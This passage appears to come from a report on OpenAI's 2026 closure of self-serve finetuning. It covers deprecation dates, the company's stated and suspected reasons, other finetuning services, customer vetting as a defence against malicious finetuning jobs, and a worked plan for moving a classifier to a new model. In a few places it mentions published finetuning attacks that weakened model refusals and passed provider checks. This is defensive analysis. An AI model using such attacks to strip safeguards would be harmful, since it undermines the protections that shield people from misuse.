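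| 23 October 2026 | OpenAI removes finetuned versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4, GPT-4.1 nano, o4-mini, babbage-002 and davinci-002 |
| 15 December 2026 (originally 6 January 2027) | No customer can start a new job |
| 14 January 2027 | OpenAI removes GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini, along with their finetuned versions |

The December date is the least certain. *AI Model Deadlines, December 15 to January 22* (2026), a checklist from the trade site Digital Matters, quotes an OpenAI notice that makes the cutoff three weeks earlier. OpenAI still gave the date as 6 January in mid-November, so if the quotation is accurate, customers had at most about a month's warning.

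Reinforcement finetuning ended earlier than the table suggests. A customer in the forum thread *OpenAI is winding down the fine-tuning API and platform* pointed out that o4-mini was the only model available for it, and TecAdmin's *GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and o3 Shutdown on 11 Dec 2026* (2026) confirms that OpenAI shut down o4-mini on 23 October.

OpenAI promised in May that finetuned models would keep working until it deprecated their base models. OpenAI calls a model deprecated once it has announced the model's retirement, but the model still works until its shutdown date. GPT-4.1 had no shutdown date when OpenAI made the promise. On 14 October, OpenAI set the date as 14 January, although its policy is to give at least six months' notice for generally available models. It gave no reason for the short notice, according to Digital Matters' *The GPT-4o Shutdown Is January 14* (2026). A GPT-4.1 model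 finetuned on 15 December would work for 30 days.

These customers also cannot finetune a newer OpenAI model. OpenAI recommends GPT-6 Luna as the replacement, but only without finetuning. When OpenAI replaced its first finetuning interface in 2023, customers lost their old models but could train new ones, according to an earlier edition of OpenAI's *Deprecations*. In August 2024, OpenAI announced that new training on babbage-002 and davinci-002 would end that October, but said models already finetuned would not be affected. Those finetuned models were among those due for removal in October 2026. Digital Matters' *OpenAI Shuts Off Seventeen Models on October 23* (2026) warns that the reassurance was still on the same page as the new shutdown dates, where customers could easily mistake it for current policy.

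### OpenAI's reasons and other explanations

OpenAI explained the closure in an email to developers, quoted in *OpenAI is shutting down self-serve fine-tuning* (Sawers, 2026). The company said that newer models such as GPT-5.5 follow instructions and formats much better, that prompting is now cheaper and faster, and that "we're seeing fewer use cases that require fine-tuning".

The claim about instructions is plausible for some tasks, and many customers who once finetuned a model to get a consistent format probably no longer need to. But in the test by He and colleagues, a small finetuned model easily beat GPT-5.6 Sol, even though Sol is newer than the model in the email and had detailed written rules. Docusign's savings show that prompting isn't always cheaper either. In the thread *What will happen to the fine tuned projects on Open AI portal*, a customer who finetuned GPT-4.1 to play fictional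 characters says that prompting and retrieval together can't produce a consistent personality.

Demand for finetuning has plausibly fallen, but no public figures confirm it. In 2024 OpenAI reported that thousands of organisations had trained hundreds of thousands of models, and it has given no comparable figure since. davevoutila (2026), in *Announcing extended support for Fine Tuning gpt-4o and gpt-4o-mini*, says that "hundreds of customers" had put trillions of tokens through finetuned versions of those two models at Microsoft. That is heavy traffic from few customers, which fits the view of Laurie Voss of Arize, a company that sells monitoring tools. Voss, quoted by Sawers, thinks a few specialised companies now train more than ever, while the average AI engineer doesn't want to finetune at all.

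Customers often guess that cost is the reason. One in the thread *OpenAI's self-serve fine-tuning availability* suggests that OpenAI wants to save money, and another elsewhere suspects a shortage of processors. The slowdown in September 2025 shows that hardware was short at least once. A provider must also keep old base models running for the few customers whose finetuned models depend on them. OpenAI has not published what the service cost to run, so this explanation is conjecture.

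Safety is another possible reason for closing the service. The published attacks that Egler and colleagues reproduced had all passed OpenAI's checks, and closing the service would stop them. OpenAI's retirement policy allows shorter notice when there are safety or compliance concerns, and the notice for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 was short, but OpenAI hasn't said that it used this exception. It also let existing customers keep training for seven months after the announcement, which would be strange if it saw an urgent danger, though perhaps less so if it worried mainly about new accounts.

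OpenAI's Decisions API, which opened to all customers in autumn 2026, may replace some finetuned classifiers. It chooses between options that the customer specifies and estimates its confidence in the choice. UA.News' *OpenAI opens Decisions API to all customers*, which relays a TechCrunch report, says that on some tasks it answers in 100 to 180 milliseconds instead of one to three seconds. The confidence estimate could matter more than the speed, because GPT-5.6 Sol did badly in He and colleagues' test largely by treating too many questions as ambiguous. A customer with labelled examples could use a confidence score to adjust the threshold for calling a question ambiguous, without any training. OpenAI has not presented the product as a substitute for finetuning, and it would not help anyone who needs free text.

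### What remains at the end of 2026

Other providers still offer finetuning, but on very different terms.

| Service | Base models | Methods include | Who may use it | Who holds the weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Foundry | Some OpenAI models; open-weight models such as Llama 3.3 70B | SFT; RFT for o4-mini and GPT-5 | Microsoft's cloud customers; GPT-5 by invitation only | Microsoft |
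| Amazon Bedrock | Nova models, several Llama models, Claude 3 Haiku | SFT | AWS customers; loosened safeguards need approval | AWS |
| Google Vertex AI | Gemini models | SFT | Google's cloud customers | Google |
| Thinking Machines' Tinker | Open-weight models | Any training loop the customer writes, for adapters only | Developers with an account | The customer can download them |
| Crusoe | A selection of open-weight models | Training on an uploaded dataset | Crusoe's customers, without reserving hardware | Crusoe returns them to the customer |

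Microsoft finetunes some of the same models as OpenAI, but many of OpenAI's customers were too late to switch. In February 2026 davevoutila announced that Microsoft would keep training GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini until at least the end of September, and serve the finetuned models until 31 March 2027. Only organisations that had become finetuning customers for those models by 31 March 2026 were eligible, and OpenAI gave its closure notice five weeks after that date.

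Microsoft said it would end training on GPT-4.1 and o4-mini when it retired the base models, and serve finetuned versions for another year. Under its May schedule, finetuned GPT-4.1 runs until October 2027. If both statements still hold, training on GPT-4.1 ended in about October 2026, the same month OpenAI gave its customers notice. A company already on Foundry gets a year to find a replacement, but a new customer may have access only to the open-weight models.

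OpenAI will retire GPT-5 from its own API on 11 December 2026. Microsoft's schedule is separate, but a customer invited to finetune GPT-5 should still find out how long Microsoft will serve the finetuned model before spending weeks on a grader.

Most Amazon customers who want to finetune a recent model will choose a Nova model, because Claude 3 Haiku is now old. Sawers reported in May that Google still offered managed finetuning of Gemini to enterprise customers. This report covers Google's service in less detail because there is little public evidence about its safety checks.

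The services for open-weight models give customers more control over how long their finetuned models stay available. Crusoe returns the finetuned weights in a standard file format, according to Help Net Security, and the customer can run them at Crusoe or anywhere else. Baseten also lets customers download checkpoints. Snowflake does not, so its customers could still face the same problem as OpenAI's, even if the base model is public. Holding the weights is the surest way to keep a model available, because no provider can retire the customer's copy, but the customer must then find hardware, fix security holes and decide when the model is too old.

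### Restricted access as a defence

A provider that vets its customers can turn away some attackers before they upload anything. It might check that a company exists, ask what its product does, and agree on what the finetuned model may be used for. Vetting also makes it harder to return after losing access. Someone who had access as a hospital supplier, for example, would need another business that passes the checks, whereas without vetting they could open a new account with a different email address.

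Vetting also leaves staff with fewer cases to examine. In the earlier example, 100 of 100,000 jobs are malicious, and an automatic check wrongly flags 999 legitimate ones. If vetting reduced the service to 5,000 jobs, one of them malicious, the same check would wrongly flag about 50, few enough for staff to phone each flagged customer. Fewer than 2% of the flags would be right, though, so staff should start by asking about the job rather than accusing the customer.

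In this example, the provider keeps out 99 malicious jobs and about 94,900 legitimate ones, or almost 960 for each malicious job. The automatic check turned away only 11. The figures are invented, but any provider that moves from open sign-up to a short list of approved companies will exclude far more honest customers than attackers.

Those customers are mostly small. A start-up with no trading history has little to show a reviewer, and a clinic may not have anyone to fill in the forms. Outside safety researchers lose access too, and under an invitation scheme the provider would decide who tests its defences. Qi and colleagues could attack GPT-3.5 Turbo, and Zhang, He and colleagues could repair GPT-4.1, because both groups could run jobs at OpenAI like any other customer.

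Vetting customers does not prevent accidental harm. A reputable hospital can weaken a model's refusals by training it on ordinary notes, so its finetuned model needs the same safety test as anyone else's. Vetting also does not stop someone who steals an approved customer's password.

OpenAI's conditions of May and July 2026 limited finetuning to organisations that had used it before, but did not vet them. An attacker with an old, active account could still finetune, while a hospital new to finetuning could not. The conditions probably stopped attackers from finetuning through new accounts, but OpenAI has not said that this was their purpose.

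Some customers who can't finetune a closed model will write better prompts instead. Others will finetune an open-weight model, often at a service that returns the weights, and that provider can no longer monitor the model once the customer runs it elsewhere. Help Net Security reports Crusoe's claim that more teams are choosing open-weight models so they can own the result. Crusoe benefits if people believe this, and nobody has published figures on where OpenAI's customers went. The claim is still plausible, because new customers can now finetune few closed models.

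The safety benefit of limiting finetuning to invited users depends on how much more capable the closed model is than the open model an attacker could use instead. If the closed model is far more capable, an attacker who switches to the open one can do less harm, even without any monitoring. If the two are about equally capable, the restriction only moves the attacker to a model whose use the provider can't monitor. Invitation-only access therefore makes the most sense for a provider's strongest models, and much less sense for a model like GPT-4.1 mini, which a determined attacker could probably replace with a recent open-weight model in an afternoon.

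The case for open sign-up is that most finetuning jobs are harmless, small customers benefit, and a host that keeps the weights can monitor the models it trains. It is a good policy for older and smaller closed models, provided that the checks on data and finished models work. Ending finetuning altogether removes finetuning as a route of attack and frees the provider from testing thousands of models. Customers lose little if newer models can do their tasks from a prompt, but those with a narrow task and heavy traffic, like Docusign, lose the most. Returning the weights protects customers from closures like OpenAI's and lets a hospital keep everything on its own machines. It suits base models that are already public but would be reckless for a closed frontier model.

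### Moving to a new base model

Consider an insurer that uses a finetuned GPT-4.1 mini at OpenAI to sort customers' letters into 20 categories. On 14 October 2026 it learns that the model will stop working on 14 January. It has 92 days, and the last few weeks fall over Christmas and New Year. To avoid a gap in service, it needs

$$T_{\text{data}} + T_{\text{train}} + T_{\text{test}} + T_{\text{parallel}} + T_{\text{switch}} \le 92$$

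where each $T$ is the number of days that one stage takes. Training is usually the shortest. If the insurer allows three weeks for the data, one for training, two for tests, four for running both models and one for the switch, it needs 77 days. That leaves 15 days if something goes wrong, which isn't enough to start again with another base model. Six months' notice would have left time for a second attempt.

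The insurer begins by rebuilding its dataset. It takes the original training file, which it should have kept, and adds letters from the past year, since the kinds of claim may have changed. Staff correct the labels on these letters, because copying the old model's answers, though quicker, would teach the new model the old one's mistakes. The new examples also need to include the standing instructions that the insurer will use with the new model, and the insurer has to hold back a fresh set of letters for testing.

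OpenAI is also closing Evals, its tool for storing and running customers' tests, so the insurer may need to move its tests elsewhere. According to OpenAI, existing tests became read-only on 31 October and the tool closes on 30 November, halfway through the insurer's migration. OpenAI recommends moving tests to Promptfoo, a separate testing program.

Next, the insurer chooses a base model. It should try GPT-6 Luna with a good prompt first, because that takes a day and might be enough. Luna costs less per token than GPT-4.1 mini, but Digital Matters warns that it reasons before answering by default, which can make it slower, raise the bill and break older software. The insurer can turn the reasoning off. If Luna gets, say, 88% of the letters right and the old model 95%, the insurer then finetunes an open-weight model at a service that returns the weights. It trains three times with different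 random seeds, since a single bad run could lead it to reject a suitable model.

The old safety results don't apply to the new model, because a different base model refuses different requests and finetuning may weaken its refusals by a different amount. The insurer therefore tests the finished model on harmful requests, with the insurer's own instructions in place. The new provider will also have its own data check, which may reject a file that OpenAI accepted. Some letters describe violent injuries, so the insurer should upload a sample early to see whether it passes.

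Once the new model passes, the insurer sends every incoming letter to both models but acts only on the old model's answer. OpenAI similarly advises customers to run representative requests through both models and compare their outputs, delay and cost. The insurer has to do this before 14 January, because the old model is unavailable afterwards.

Running both models on the same letters also makes the accuracy test much cheaper. When they choose the same category, they are both right or both wrong, so staff need to read only the letters on which they disagree. Let $b$ be the number that only the new model gets right, $c$ the number that only the old model gets right, and $n$ the total. The difference in accuracy and its approximate standard error are

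$$\Delta = \frac{b-c}{n}, \qquad \text{SE} \approx \frac{\sqrt{b+c}}{n}$$

Suppose the models disagree on 600 of 10,000 letters. The new model is right on 300 of these, the old one on 250, and neither on the remaining 50. The new model is then 0.5 percentage points more accurate, with a standard error of 0.23 points. Staff only have to read those 600 letters to measure the difference far more precisely than they would with a separate test of 2,200 letters for each model. They should also look at which letters the new model gets wrong, because an insurer would accept a few more misfiled changes of address if the new model never overlooked a complaint with a legal deadline.

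The insurer should switch gradually, giving the new model 5% of letters for a few days, then half, then all of them. It can return to the old model at any point before the shutdown. After that date, according to TecAdmin, requests to the old model return an error and OpenAI doesn't redirect them to a replacement, so any program the insurer forgot to update will fail. OpenAI sometimes sells dedicated capacity that keeps a retired model running, but customers have to negotiate this with its sales team, and OpenAI doesn't say whether it covers finetuned models.

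A finetuned model has to last long enough to recover the cost of all this work. If the migration takes $24,000 of staff time and the new model saves $8,000 a month, the insurer recovers the cost in three months. A model that lasts two years would save eight times the cost, while one trained at OpenAI on 15 December would become unavailable after saving a third of it. Because the insurer now holds its own weights, it can load the same model elsewhere without retraining if the new provider also closes its service.
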